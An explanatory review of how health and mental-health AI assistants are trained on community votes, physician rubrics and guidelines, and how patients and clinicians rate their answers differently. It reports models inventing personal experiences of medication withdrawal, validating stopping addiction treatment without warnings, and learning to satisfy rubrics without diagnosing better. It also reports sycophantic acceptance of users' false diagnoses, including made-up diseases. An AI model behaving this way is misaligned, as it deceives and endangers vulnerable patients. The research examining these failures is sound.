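| Practical guidance | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

A second round of DPO, on 675 pairs from the crowdworkers' own ratings, left LLUMI roughly level with GPT-5-nano, an inexpensive OpenAI model.

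Surprisingly, a model trained to write like a forum's members did much better than the members. One likely explanation is that Mistral-7B was already a chatbot and kept writing like one. On a formality scale from 0 to 1, the original comments averaged 0.53 and LLUMI's replies 0.98. Crowdworkers may like polished answers, as they liked GPT-5-nano's. The ratings did not include Mistral-7B before its training, so they cannot be used to tell how much the votes contributed.

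The crowdworkers who judged safety were not clinicians and may not have been in crisis themselves. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 judged answers to 100 counselling questions. LLUMI scored slightly higher overall than GPT-4 but had the worst score of the four models for unsolicited medical advice, 0.10 compared with 0.01 for GPT-4. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes may reflect "what feels good to bystanders" more than what helps the person in distress. They recommend that a human always decide what to post, which is sensible because a forum member can notice when a draft misses the point.

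Kim's group built a second tool that revises a member's draft, trained on rewrites by GPT-5-nano rather than on votes. Participants preferred a revised comment to the original in 84% of comparisons, but they rated LLUMI's revisions only 2.7 out of 5 for keeping the writer's style. To keep the tone natural, the instructions for the rewrites ruled out recommending crisis hotlines. Leaving hotlines out may suit a forum whose regulars have often heard the suggestion, but a clinician would usually want someone in immediate danger to have a number to call.

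Good support norms can also become bad when a machine follows them. In *Follow the Rules (or Not)*, Mittal, Kasson and colleagues (2026) listed the norms of five Reddit forums for recovery from opioid use, drawing on the forums' written rules, differences between high- and low-scoring comments, and 61 earlier papers. They then had GPT-4, a 2023 model, answer 17,341 posts and used another language model, checked against human judgements, to decide whether each answer followed each norm.

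GPT-4 avoided overloading people with information in 85% of answers, acknowledged or normalised their struggles in 75% and offered hope in 60%. It did worse on norms that protect people from bad advice. It broke the rule against prescriptive guidance in 35% of answers, for example by recommending specific doses, and cited a source in only 5%.

Members of these forums also expect helpers to share their own experience. GPT-4 followed this norm in 30% of its answers by making up experiences. In one answer, it claimed to have come off the same medication as the person asking. If a member had written this, the reader could reasonably take comfort from it or ask what helped. But GPT-4's claim was false, and someone might follow a dosing suggestion because they believed the writer had tried it.

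Validation can go wrong too. When a person wanted to stop their medication for opioid addiction, GPT-4 called the feeling completely valid and didn't mention the risks. The clinical experts on Mittal and colleagues' team thought a helper should gently ask why the person wanted to stop. An experienced member might well do that, because the norm of taking people seriously allows disagreement. A model that has learned only the phrases that usually accompany support may never question the person's decision.

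Even the choice of words depends on who is speaking. People in recovery sometimes jokingly call themselves "addicts", but the same word can be stigmatising when it comes from software, and the US National Institute on Drug Abuse advises against the term. GPT-4 followed the written rules more reliably, respecting anonymity in 94% of answers and avoiding the promotion of products or clinics in 99%.

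GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer assistants may invent experiences less often, but training on approval could bring the problem back. Communities value personal experience, as the comments in *VASTU* suggest, so a reply that begins "I went through this too" will often be the preferred one in a pair. DPO then makes the model more likely to write that sentence, which was true when a member wrote it but would be false from the model. Nothing in the DPO formula accounts for this difference. Developers would have to remove or rewrite such replies before training, or penalise invented experience separately.

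### Consent and whose approval counts

Someone who posts in a recovery forum is asking other members for help. A developer can copy the post because it is public, but its writer hasn't necessarily agreed to help train a chatbot. Stanford's researchers collected their data under Reddit's terms for software access, without any agreement with the company, and they note that users own what they write under those terms. A developer who buys a licence from Reddit still has no agreement with the people who wrote the posts.

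In the LLUMI study, Kim and colleagues paid the crowdworkers who rated replies and obtained their informed consent. They describe removing identifying details from the r/SuicideWatch posts and withholding the raw data, but do not mention asking the people who wrote the posts for permission. Chu and colleagues point out that some of the tweets they used disclose diagnoses or body weight, and that people often wrote their tweets assuming they could not be identified. Collecting many posts from one account makes its owner easier to identify.

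Asking millions of writers individually isn't practical, and Gerard and Volkova argue that learning from existing behaviour spares vulnerable people the distress of rating upsetting material. That is a fair reason not to send them questionnaires, but developers should still inform them. Gerard and Volkova say that acceptance of a post is not consent, and they call for openness about the use of a community's data, a way to opt out where feasible, and consultation before anyone deploys such a model for a mental health forum. A developer could explain the plan to moderators and members and leave out the posts of anyone who objects. This needs to happen before training, because it is hard to remove one person's influence from a finished model. The explanation still wouldn't reach people who have left the forum or died.

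A community's approval also doesn't reflect all its members equally. People who read without voting have no influence, nor do those who left because they felt unwelcome. Stanford notes that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, and that people can see a comment's score before they vote, so an early lead attracts more votes. Pairing replies for comparison adds another imbalance. A post with $n$ replies can supply up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 for a post with 5 replies and 1,225 for one with 50. A question about a common complaint can therefore count for over a hundred times as much as one about a rare complication, although the person with the complication may have had more trouble finding an answer elsewhere.

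Choosing replies by density makes minorities even less visible. Suppose 90% of a lupus forum's accepted replies about rashes describe how they look on light skin and 10% describe how they look on dark skin, and that each group's replies are equally similar to one another but far from the other group's. A typical reply about light skin then has nine times the density of one about dark skin. Because the software always picks the denser reply, it picks the light-skin description in every comparison between the two, rather than nine times in ten. A model trained on those pairs learns to avoid the dark-skin description even when the person asking has dark skin, unless the search for similar questions finds enough posts from people like them.

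## Training and testing a model on clinicians' judgement

Developers who don't want to rely on a community's votes can pay clinicians to judge answers. They then know who made each judgement and can ask for the reasons. But a clinician's opinion of one answer can't be used to score another, so developers often have clinicians write down what a good answer should contain, then use software to grade answers against those criteria.

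### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI published the best-known test of this kind, HealthBench, in 2025. The company worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 realistic conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The doctors wrote a separate rubric for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of the criteria. A response gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

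A second model, GPT-4.1 in the original version, reads each answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for every criterion met, including negative ones}}{\text{total positive points available}}$$

Suppose someone who has taken an antidepressant for six years asks how to stop. An assistant replies that they shouldn't stop suddenly, that they should agree a schedule with their doctor, and that they may feel dizzy or low, but that withdrawal is always over within two weeks. This invented rubric follows HealthBench's format:

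| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against stopping suddenly | +8 | Yes |
| Says to agree the speed with the prescriber | +6 | Yes |
| Names common withdrawal symptoms | +5 | Yes |
| Says to pause or go back up if symptoms become hard to bear | +7 | No |
| Asks which drug and dose the person takes | +4 | No |
| States that withdrawal always ends within two weeks | −8 | Yes |

The answer earns $8 + 6 + 5 - 8 = 11$ of 30 points, or 37%. Without the false claim, it would score 63%. An answer that met all five positive criteria but still made the false claim would score $22/30$, or 73%, so a thorough answer with a dangerous mistake can outscore a shorter one without it. An assistant that explained how to measure a dose smaller than the smallest tablet would earn no points for doing so, because the rubric has no criterion for it.

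Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's rubrics to grade Google's AI Overviews. They put 3,611 of the test's questions to Google in September 2026, and an overview appeared for 96.4% of them. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. They did better on accuracy (54.2%) than on completeness (21.6%), as one would partly expect from summaries that average 283 words. More worryingly, where physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, the overview contained that claim in 22.2% of cases.

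### How far the physicians agreed

GPT-4.1 seems to grade about as well as a physician would. Agnoli and colleagues found that its agreement with physicians was 0.707, where 1 is perfect agreement, while physicians' agreement with each other was 0.681. GPT-4.1 is therefore a reasonable substitute for a physician, but the physicians' score also shows how much they differ from each other.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians independently judged whether an answer met a criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Physicians said "met" 77% of the time, and two people randomly answering "met" at that rate would disagree in $2 \times 0.77 \times 0.23 \approx 35\%$ of cases. The physicians therefore agreed somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

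Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so replacing a few harsh physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation left out information that the user could have supplied. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference, and most of the disagreement remained unexplained.

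These figures concern only whether answers met 34 criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. They don't show whether a second physician would have written the same rubric or given each item the same points. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians assigned these points without a transparent reason for ranking one item above another or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

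### Newer tests and the latest scores

The original HealthBench no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a review of medical benchmarks, reports testing eight models on it, from GPT-6 Astra to much weaker ones. Their scores had a standard deviation of at most 4 points, so the project left HealthBench out of its index. Researchers now more often report HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, or HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing an assistant for clinicians.

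The table shows results from November 2026 in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model from the South Korean company NAVER. The last column is a multiple-choice test on published cases, which asks for the diagnosis or the next step:

| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | Published cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, before NAVER's training | 23.8 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
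| KMed-31B, after it | 51.5 | 59.2 | 77.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 66.5 | 87.7 |

NAVER's training more than doubled the model's score on HealthBench Hard but left its score on published cases unchanged. The model evidently learned to write answers that satisfy rubrics, for example by asking for missing details, without getting better at diagnosis. This training didn't require rubrics written by physicians, since another language model wrote the ones NAVER used. Longer answers also tend to meet more criteria, and these scores aren't adjusted for length.

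Newer models have since come out, and *InclusionMed* breaks down HealthBench Professional results by type of task for the ten models that lead its index. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 on patient communication and 63.6 on clinical decision-making, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.8 and 59.5. All ten scored higher on communication than on decision-making. They differed most on safety and ethics, where scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5.

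### ClinAlign: from preferences to principles

Rubrics can also be used to train models. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with 7,034 medical questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer to each question. They were unanimous on 55.2% of the questions and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. The physicians agreed with the original users' choices less often than with one another's.

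GPT-5.1 then drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on the answer that most of the physicians preferred. One physician corrected the draft and another checked the corrections, and they repeated this until both accepted the rubric. Three-quarters of the rubrics needed only one round. The 111 physicians worked 632 hours in total and were paid $24 an hour. That averages less than six minutes per question, split between at least two physicians, so some of the checking must have been quick.

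Paying physicians to review every new question would be expensive, so Lyu and colleagues looked for advice that recurred across rubrics. They sorted the rubrics by urgency, uncertainty, whether the user was a professional, and which of 21 types of task was involved, such as medication safety or explaining test results. Software grouped similar criteria within each category, GPT-5.1 summarised each group, and physicians edited the summaries into 119 principles. Under one principle, an assistant facing a serious question that can't be settled without an examination or test should state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis and suggest a low-risk way to find out more.

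For a new question, GPT-5.1 picks the categories, looks up their principles (about 23 on average) and turns them into a rubric. This let the researchers add 16,872 questions without physicians writing anything new. The model being trained writes eight answers to each question, another model grades them against the rubric, and the training software makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. An assistant can also use the principles without training, by writing a rubric for the user's question and revising its draft to fit. Scores rose over the first few revisions and then levelled off.

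These are the results for a small model, Qwen3-4B:

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench Hard | Full HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 40.6 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 |
| Rubrics built from principles | 24.4 | 51.1 |
| The same, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 |

Most of the gain on the hard questions came from the uncorrected drafts. Physicians' corrections added 1.7 points on those questions and 4.1 on the full test. The drafts already reflected physicians' choices between answers, which suggests that those choices may matter more than physicians' line-by-line editing. Lyu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

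A larger model, Qwen3-30B, rose from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench Hard. When ClinAlign came out in February 2026, that score was slightly above that of OpenAI's 2025 model o3 (31.6%) and slightly below that of the medical model Baichuan-M2 (34.7%). It is no longer a leading score and is well below the 42.3% and 51.5% in NAVER's November results, although the gap is approximate because NAVER used a different model as grader.

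### Chatbots that answer from guidelines

Developers can also give an assistant clinicians' judgement by having it search clinical guidelines when someone asks a question. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* describes ten chatbots that Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) built for people with rheumatic diseases in Germany. Each used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and searched only the current German guideline for one disease. Thirteen clinics and several patient organisations publicised the chatbots, which gave 6,291 answers between September 2025 and January 2026.

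Users rated 42.5% of the answers and gave 92.9% of those a "like", so 39% of all the answers received one. Approval across all the answers could range from 39%, if users disliked every answer they didn't rate, to 97%, if they liked them all. People who found the chatbot useless may have closed it without rating the answers.

A like is also weak evidence that an answer was correct. A language model that rheumatologists had helped to set up and check rated 79.1% of the answers fully correct, 14.9% partly correct and 6.0% incorrect, with errors that could cause harm. By that rating, about 1,315 answers weren't fully correct, but users gave only 190 dislikes in total, so at least 85% of those answers received no dislike. Of the 190 dislikes, 125 were complaints that the answer was insufficient. Likes do show that many users found the answers helpful. In a separate questionnaire, 84% found them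 easy to understand, but only 67% found them trustworthy.

Some of the errors came from following a guideline. One chatbot said that no JAK inhibitors, a class of drugs, were approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of spinal arthritis. That matched the guideline, but regulators had since approved some, and a patient commented that Rinvoq and Xeljanz were among them.

The chatbots also did not always keep to their guidelines, despite instructions to do so. The grading model rated only 45.0% of answers as fully supported by the retrieved passages, though its ratings agreed only weakly with a rheumatologist's. Some unsupported answers were clinically appropriate and came from GPT-4o's general training. A user who sees "based on the guideline" can't tell which sentences are actually based on it.

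### What physicians' rubrics leave out

Physicians' rubrics mostly agree with clinical guidelines. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers test medical AI, used a language model with manual checks to compare HealthBench Professional's criteria with guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, guidelines supported 881 and contradicted 28. This agreement is reassuring where the guidelines are sound, but the rubrics will also share the guidelines' mistakes. Before 2019, for example, they would have shared mistakes about antidepressant withdrawal.

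Rubrics can also include much more than a doctor would normally say. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese cases. When physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 of the cases, their answers met only 34% of the criteria. Most of these physicians were still in training, and the researchers had removed cases that were easy for models, but a busy doctor is also unlikely to cover 30 points in one reply. This matters for claims that models outperform doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports one such claim, which OpenAI made for GPT-5.4 when it launched HealthBench Professional. A model can score higher by mentioning more things, but a patient may not prefer the longer answer or remember the important part of it.

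Patients may care about burdens that physicians didn't think to list, such as years of measuring out tiny doses. None of the five benchmarks in InclusionMed's index is mainly about helping patients and the public, so a model could rise in that ranking without becoming more useful to them.

Good practice also depends on where the patient lives. Zheng and colleagues based their criteria on Chinese practice and regulations. Of the 338 tasks in *InclusionMed* with an identifiable country, 318 were American. Advice that is correct in one country can lose marks under a rubric written for another. This could have happened with chickenpox vaccination while British and American policy differed.

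### When doctors would choose differently

Some medical decisions have more than one defensible answer because they depend on values. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 such dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. The researchers gave the cases once to each of 25 American physicians and ten times to each of 12 language models.

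In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. Each physician answered only once, so an individual doctor might be just as consistent. But millions of people who use the same model get a single opinion instead of the range that patients of 25 doctors get.

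Chandak and colleagues also estimated which values lay behind the choices. They labelled each option according to whether it promoted or violated four principles of medical ethics, which are respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy, $A$), doing good ($B$), avoiding harm ($N$) and fairness ($J$). If $p$ is the proportion of times that someone picks the first option, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w_A d_A + w_B d_B + w_N d_N + w_J d_J$$

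Each $d$ ranges from −2 to 2 and measures how much better the first option does on that principle than the second. Each $w$ is the weight that best fits the person's choices across all the cases. Suppose holding the patient is 1 point better on doing good and on avoiding harm, 2 points worse on autonomy, and equal on fairness. For a doctor with a weight of 1 on autonomy and 0.5 on each of the others, the weighted sum is $0.5 + 0.5 - 2 = -1$, so the doctor would choose to hold the patient about 27% of the time.

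With the weights expressed as shares that add up to 100%, autonomy made up 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Eight of the 12 models were no further from the group's profile than most individual physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy only 6.1% to 12.8%.

The exact shares are uncertain. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the top-ranked value stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, although the order of models by distance from the physicians changed little. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic hospitals. Companies have since replaced several of the models. The study also included no patients. A model could match the average doctor perfectly and still give the wrong advice to a patient who would rather have a shorter life than a long hospital stay.

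The models' explanations were more balanced than their choices. The explanations usually covered the values on both sides before recommending one option, so a careful reader could find reasons to disagree.

### Whether good answers lead to good decisions

All these tests grade what a model writes, but a person using the model has to describe the problem, understand the reply and decide what to do. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford studied how well people do this in a randomised trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

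Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and didn't always use the chatbot's correct suggestions. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in similar terms, a chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

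All three models date from spring 2024, and current ones are far more capable. But better medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, because the models already recognised nearly every condition when they had the full description. The participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or panic and leave more out. A new trial would be needed to show whether people make better decisions with current assistants. Wilhelmi and colleagues' study of rheumatology patients can't settle this, because it didn't follow what the patients did after reading the answers.

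An assistant could make up for some of what users leave out by asking good questions, but models are still weak at this. In *InclusionMed*'s results for HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten leading models scored lowest on the criteria for gathering and clarifying information. NAVER tried to train this skill with simulated patients that hold back some details at first. The Oxford researchers also tried simulated patients, which named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, far more often than the real participants did. A model that has learned to question simulated patients may therefore still struggle with real ones.

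## Where patients and clinicians rate the same answers differently

A patient can judge whether a medical answer makes sense to them, but may not notice that it recommends the wrong drug. Several research teams have asked lay people and clinicians to rate the same answers, usually without telling them whether a person or a chatbot wrote each one. How much the two groups disagree depends on what they are judging, and the lay people aren't always the ones who favour the chatbot.

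### Accuracy

Lay people often can't tell an accurate medical answer from an inaccurate one. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 300 people medical answers from doctors and an AI. Physicians had already labelled the AI's answers as high or low in accuracy. Participants rated even the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'. The AI is long out of date, but the study tested readers' ability to spot errors, which better models don't improve.

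People can also clearly prefer some answers over others that are about equally accurate. In *Physician vs. AI-generated messages in urology* (Robinson, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), four urologists and two chatbots based on GPT-4 answered 20 common questions about an enlarged prostate. Two specialists scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 6, giving the chatbots an average of 4.5 and the urologists 4.6. Five men aged 56 to 82, three of whom had been treated for the condition, ranked the six answers to each question, with 1 as the best. The chatbots' average rank was 2.6 and the urologists' was 3.9. Training a model on those rankings would reward qualities other than accuracy.

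Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, had three specialists and three patients compare 263 pairs of answers about inflammatory bowel disease, one from GPT-3.5 and the other from a handbook written mostly by doctors. The specialists found the handbook more accurate and the patients found ChatGPT more accurate, though the differences were small. Across all six raters, overall quality scores correlated about equally with scores for empathy and accuracy (0.84 for both, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The better answers may have been both more accurate and more empathetic, but raters who liked an answer may also have given it higher marks for everything, including accuracy.

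Patients with cancer were much more sceptical of a chatbot than oncologists were. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, collected 4,257 text consultations from 17 Chinese oncologists and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Three other oncologists and 20 patients in treatment for cancer rated the replies. On treatment decisions, the patients found 93.3% of the doctors' replies at least moderately trustworthy, but only 50.7% of GPT-4's. The oncologists rated 98.0% of the doctors' replies and 96.9% of GPT-4's fully accurate, so at least 46% of GPT-4's replies were fully accurate but not even moderately trustworthy to the patients. When the messages only asked for an explanation of symptoms or test results, the patient raters trusted about 78% of the replies from either source.

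The patients may have distrusted GPT-4's replies partly because it received only the patient's side of each conversation, so its replies may have missed the point when a patient was answering a doctor's question. The patients may also have had a sensible reason to be wary. The oncologists judged that 3.1% of GPT-4's replies on treatment decisions could lead to harm, compared with 2.0% of the doctors', though that one-point difference can't justify a 43-point gap in trust.

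Clinicians judge accuracy better than patients do, but one clinician's judgment isn't enough. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators with different levels of experience compared 70 pairs of physician and chatbot answers about medicines. All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, but they disagreed about how many of the chatbot's answers contained factual errors, finding them in 33%, 46% and 56%. Robinson's two specialists had an answer key and still agreed about accuracy only slightly more often than chance would predict. Developers should have several clinicians check medical claims, preferably against the underlying evidence. Patients' ratings are useful for checking a narrower set of facts, such as whether a description of withdrawal matches their experience.

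### Omissions

Patients and clinicians tend to notice different omissions. In Bai's study, the oncologists rated 97.6% of GPT-4's replies on treatment decisions and 96.9% of the doctors' replies fully complete. The patients rated 64.7% of GPT-4's replies and 88.1% of the doctors' at least moderately complete. Both panels could be right, because Bai and colleagues asked the patients whether a reply addressed all of the person's questions, and the oncologists whether it left out anything clinically significant. A reply could cover every medical point about chemotherapy but ignore a question about whether the person can still travel to a wedding.

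A patient who doesn't know that a symptom is dangerous can't notice when an answer leaves out a warning about it. Clinicians' ratings are therefore more informative about medical omissions, while the person who asked is the best judge of whether the answer addressed their question.

Specialists in Robinson's study rated 53% of the urologists' answers incomplete, compared with 18% of the chatbots'. The typical chatbot answer was about 300 words long, which Robinson and colleagues estimate would take a doctor seven or eight minutes to type, so the urologists' omissions don't necessarily show a lack of knowledge.

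### Clarity

The intended readers are the best judges of whether an answer is clear. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 American adults and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions from a public mental health forum. Each question had one answer from a therapist and one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Both groups generally rated the chatbots' answers clearer, more supportive and more respectful. But a standard readability formula, based on word and sentence length, scored the therapists' answers as easier to read, so it would have been a poor substitute for asking people.

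Although the lay participants liked the chatbots' answers, about 76% of them said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist. The therapists rated the chatbots' answers as more professionally acceptable than other therapists' answers, but only about a quarter would recommend chatbots even for general information. The therapists' answers came from a forum and may not have been their best work, and nobody in the study received therapy, so the ratings can't show which source helps people more.

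More detail can also make an answer harder to use. In *Revolutionizing inflammatory bowel disease healthcare communication*, patients rated gastroenterologists' answers about treatment 4.54 out of 5 on average and ChatGPT's 4.21. Their comments suggested they liked the doctors' brevity and focus.

Readers can find an answer clear and still misunderstand it. Participants in Bean's trial at Oxford didn't always use a chatbot's suggestions, even when they were correct. Asking people to explain what they would do next would test their understanding better than asking them to rate an answer's clarity.

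### Empathy and emotional support

Doctors can be poor substitutes for patients in judging empathy. The two panels in Bai's study gave nearly opposite ratings. These are the percentages of replies that each panel rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy:

| What the patient asked for | Who wrote the reply | Oncologists' ratings | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | Doctors | 6% | 62% |
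| An explanation | GPT-4 | 76% | 57% |
| A treatment decision | Doctors | 30% | 70% |
| A treatment decision | GPT-4 | 47% | 17% |

An assistant trained for these patients on the oncologists' scores would have learned to imitate GPT-4's manner, even though the patients found the doctors more empathetic. The patients had all exchanged messages with oncologists before, so they may have been used to how doctors write. In Yan's study, patients also found the doctors' answers more empathetic, while the specialists saw no difference. But patients don't always prefer a doctor's manner. In Robinson's study, volunteers rated the chatbots more empathetic than the urologists, by 3.0 to 2.1 out of 5.

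Patients know whether a reply made them feel understood, but that isn't enough to show that it helped them. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a supportive reply can do: soothe people, reframe the situation by offering another way to see it, or endorse their own view of what happened and who is to blame. In the study, GPT-5.6 Luna answered nearly 3,000 Reddit posts from people venting or seeking advice, replying to each post once without a role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend role also made them more endorsing and less reframing, while the therapist role made them less endorsing and more reframing.

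Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay people then judged a sample of these replies. When both trained raters identified soothing in a reply, most of the lay people who rated that reply also recognised it in 86% of cases. For endorsement, the figure was only 60% (18 of 30), even though the questionnaire specifically asked about it. The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4, so a developer who looked only at helpfulness would have no reason to prefer the therapist's replies.

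With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could be from 42% to 75%. The trained raters agreed with each other much less about endorsement than about soothing, so they aren't an ideal standard. Endorsement can also be appropriate, since someone whose employer treated them unfairly may need to hear that it was unfair. Chi and colleagues didn't follow what happened to anyone who received such replies.

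Professionals also noticed problems in support that trained volunteers gave. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), 12 peer supporters in Singapore chatted with a distressed client simulated by GPT-4o, and six mental health professionals reviewed the recordings. The supporters generally tried not to give advice, but the professionals often thought they gave it too early. The professionals were also concerned that supporters missed signs of risk, such as when the client talked of wanting to "escape from all these". They praised some replies in which supporters briefly mentioned their own feelings.

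The two groups' ratings of how realistic the simulated client seemed agreed only weakly, but these ratings don't measure disagreement about the quality of the replies. The evidence for that disagreement is the professionals' comments. One professional reviewed each session, and some of their criticisms may reflect the norms of therapy rather than those of peer support. Their judgement is most valuable on signs of danger, which a kind supporter can still miss.

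### Fit to daily life

Researchers rarely ask raters whether they could follow the advice at home or at work, although this may be what patients know best. The closest evidence comes from Yan's handbook, where experienced patients helped write the answers to 20 of the questions. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored significantly worse than the handbook on those questions, while the two were about equal overall. The patients may have contributed knowledge about living with the disease that ChatGPT's answers lacked. But their contributions mostly concerned emotional difficulties, so ChatGPT may have been worse at that subject in particular.

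Patients' ratings should count most in judging whether advice can be followed, especially ratings from people with the same condition and similar circumstances. A pharmacist can check that a tapering schedule is safe but may not know whether someone who works night shifts could keep to it. Patients can only predict whether they will manage, so it would be better to ask them again after a month.

### Who the lay raters were

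Only 26 of the 572 lay raters in the studies by Shekar, Robinson, Yan, Bai, Wang and Chi had the relevant condition or had been treated for it, although about 70% of Wang's 150 participants had been in therapy. None of the six teams set out to recruit members of a patient community. Sim's peer supporters come closest, but they had formal training and wrote replies instead of grading them.

This limits what we can conclude from the studies about learning from patient communities. Experienced forum members might spot a bad tapering schedule that a member of the public would accept, or they might approve a false claim that the whole forum believes. Members also usually read a reply along with other people's objections, while the raters in these studies worked alone. To find out how well community members judge answers, researchers would need to have them and clinicians grade the same answers,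 including some with known errors.

### How approval teaches agreement

An assistant trained on people's approval can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong, which AI researchers call sycophancy. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) defines the medical version as a shift away from the verified answer and towards a user's false medical claim.

Suppose someone is convinced that a thyroid problem is making them tired, although tests have ruled it out. An assistant gives them two answers, one that agrees with them and one that explains the tests. If people with a false belief choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it $\log 4 \approx 1.4$ points higher than the explanation. People without the belief might choose the explanation, but they wouldn't have asked the question, so they don't rate the answers.

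Over thousands of such choices about different illnesses, raters repeatedly prefer answers that agree with the user, so the reward model can learn to reward agreement in general. Users are also often right, so even raters who check the facts will often favour an answer that agrees with the user.

Preference training then changes how often the assistant agrees. If these are the only two possible answers, the formula for the best model under a penalty for drifting gives

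$$\text{new odds of agreeing} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(\log 4)/\beta} = \text{old odds} \times 4^{1/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. An assistant that agreed with such beliefs 20% of the time would agree 50% of the time after training with $\beta = 1$, and 80% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. Clinicians who rated the same answers would usually favour the correction, because they don't share the belief.

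Training for a warm manner can have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to respond more warmly, and their error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also 40% more likely to validate false beliefs (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026). Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reject the myth, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" (Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). Although the researchers trained for warmth directly, training on people's ratings could lead to the same mistakes, because raters often reward warmth.

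Recent models still accept wrong diagnoses when patients insist on them. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model was given a patient's symptoms and listed the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then pressed for a particular diagnosis over three more turns without giving any new medical information. When that diagnosis was false, the models adopted it as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. The figure rose to 32.1% when the false diagnosis was a plausible alternative. Some models accepted diseases that the researchers had made up, and Google's Gemma-3-27B did so half the time.

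The newest consumer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both free to use, did better. They adopted the plausible false diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, and the made-up disease in 0% and 2.8%. But GPT-5.6 Luna still changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible alternative, usually to a third possibility rather than the one the patient suggested. On exam-style cases, the plausible suggestion lowered both models' accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Across all nine models, the leading diagnosis changed 65% of the time when a patient expressed doubt without naming a disease.

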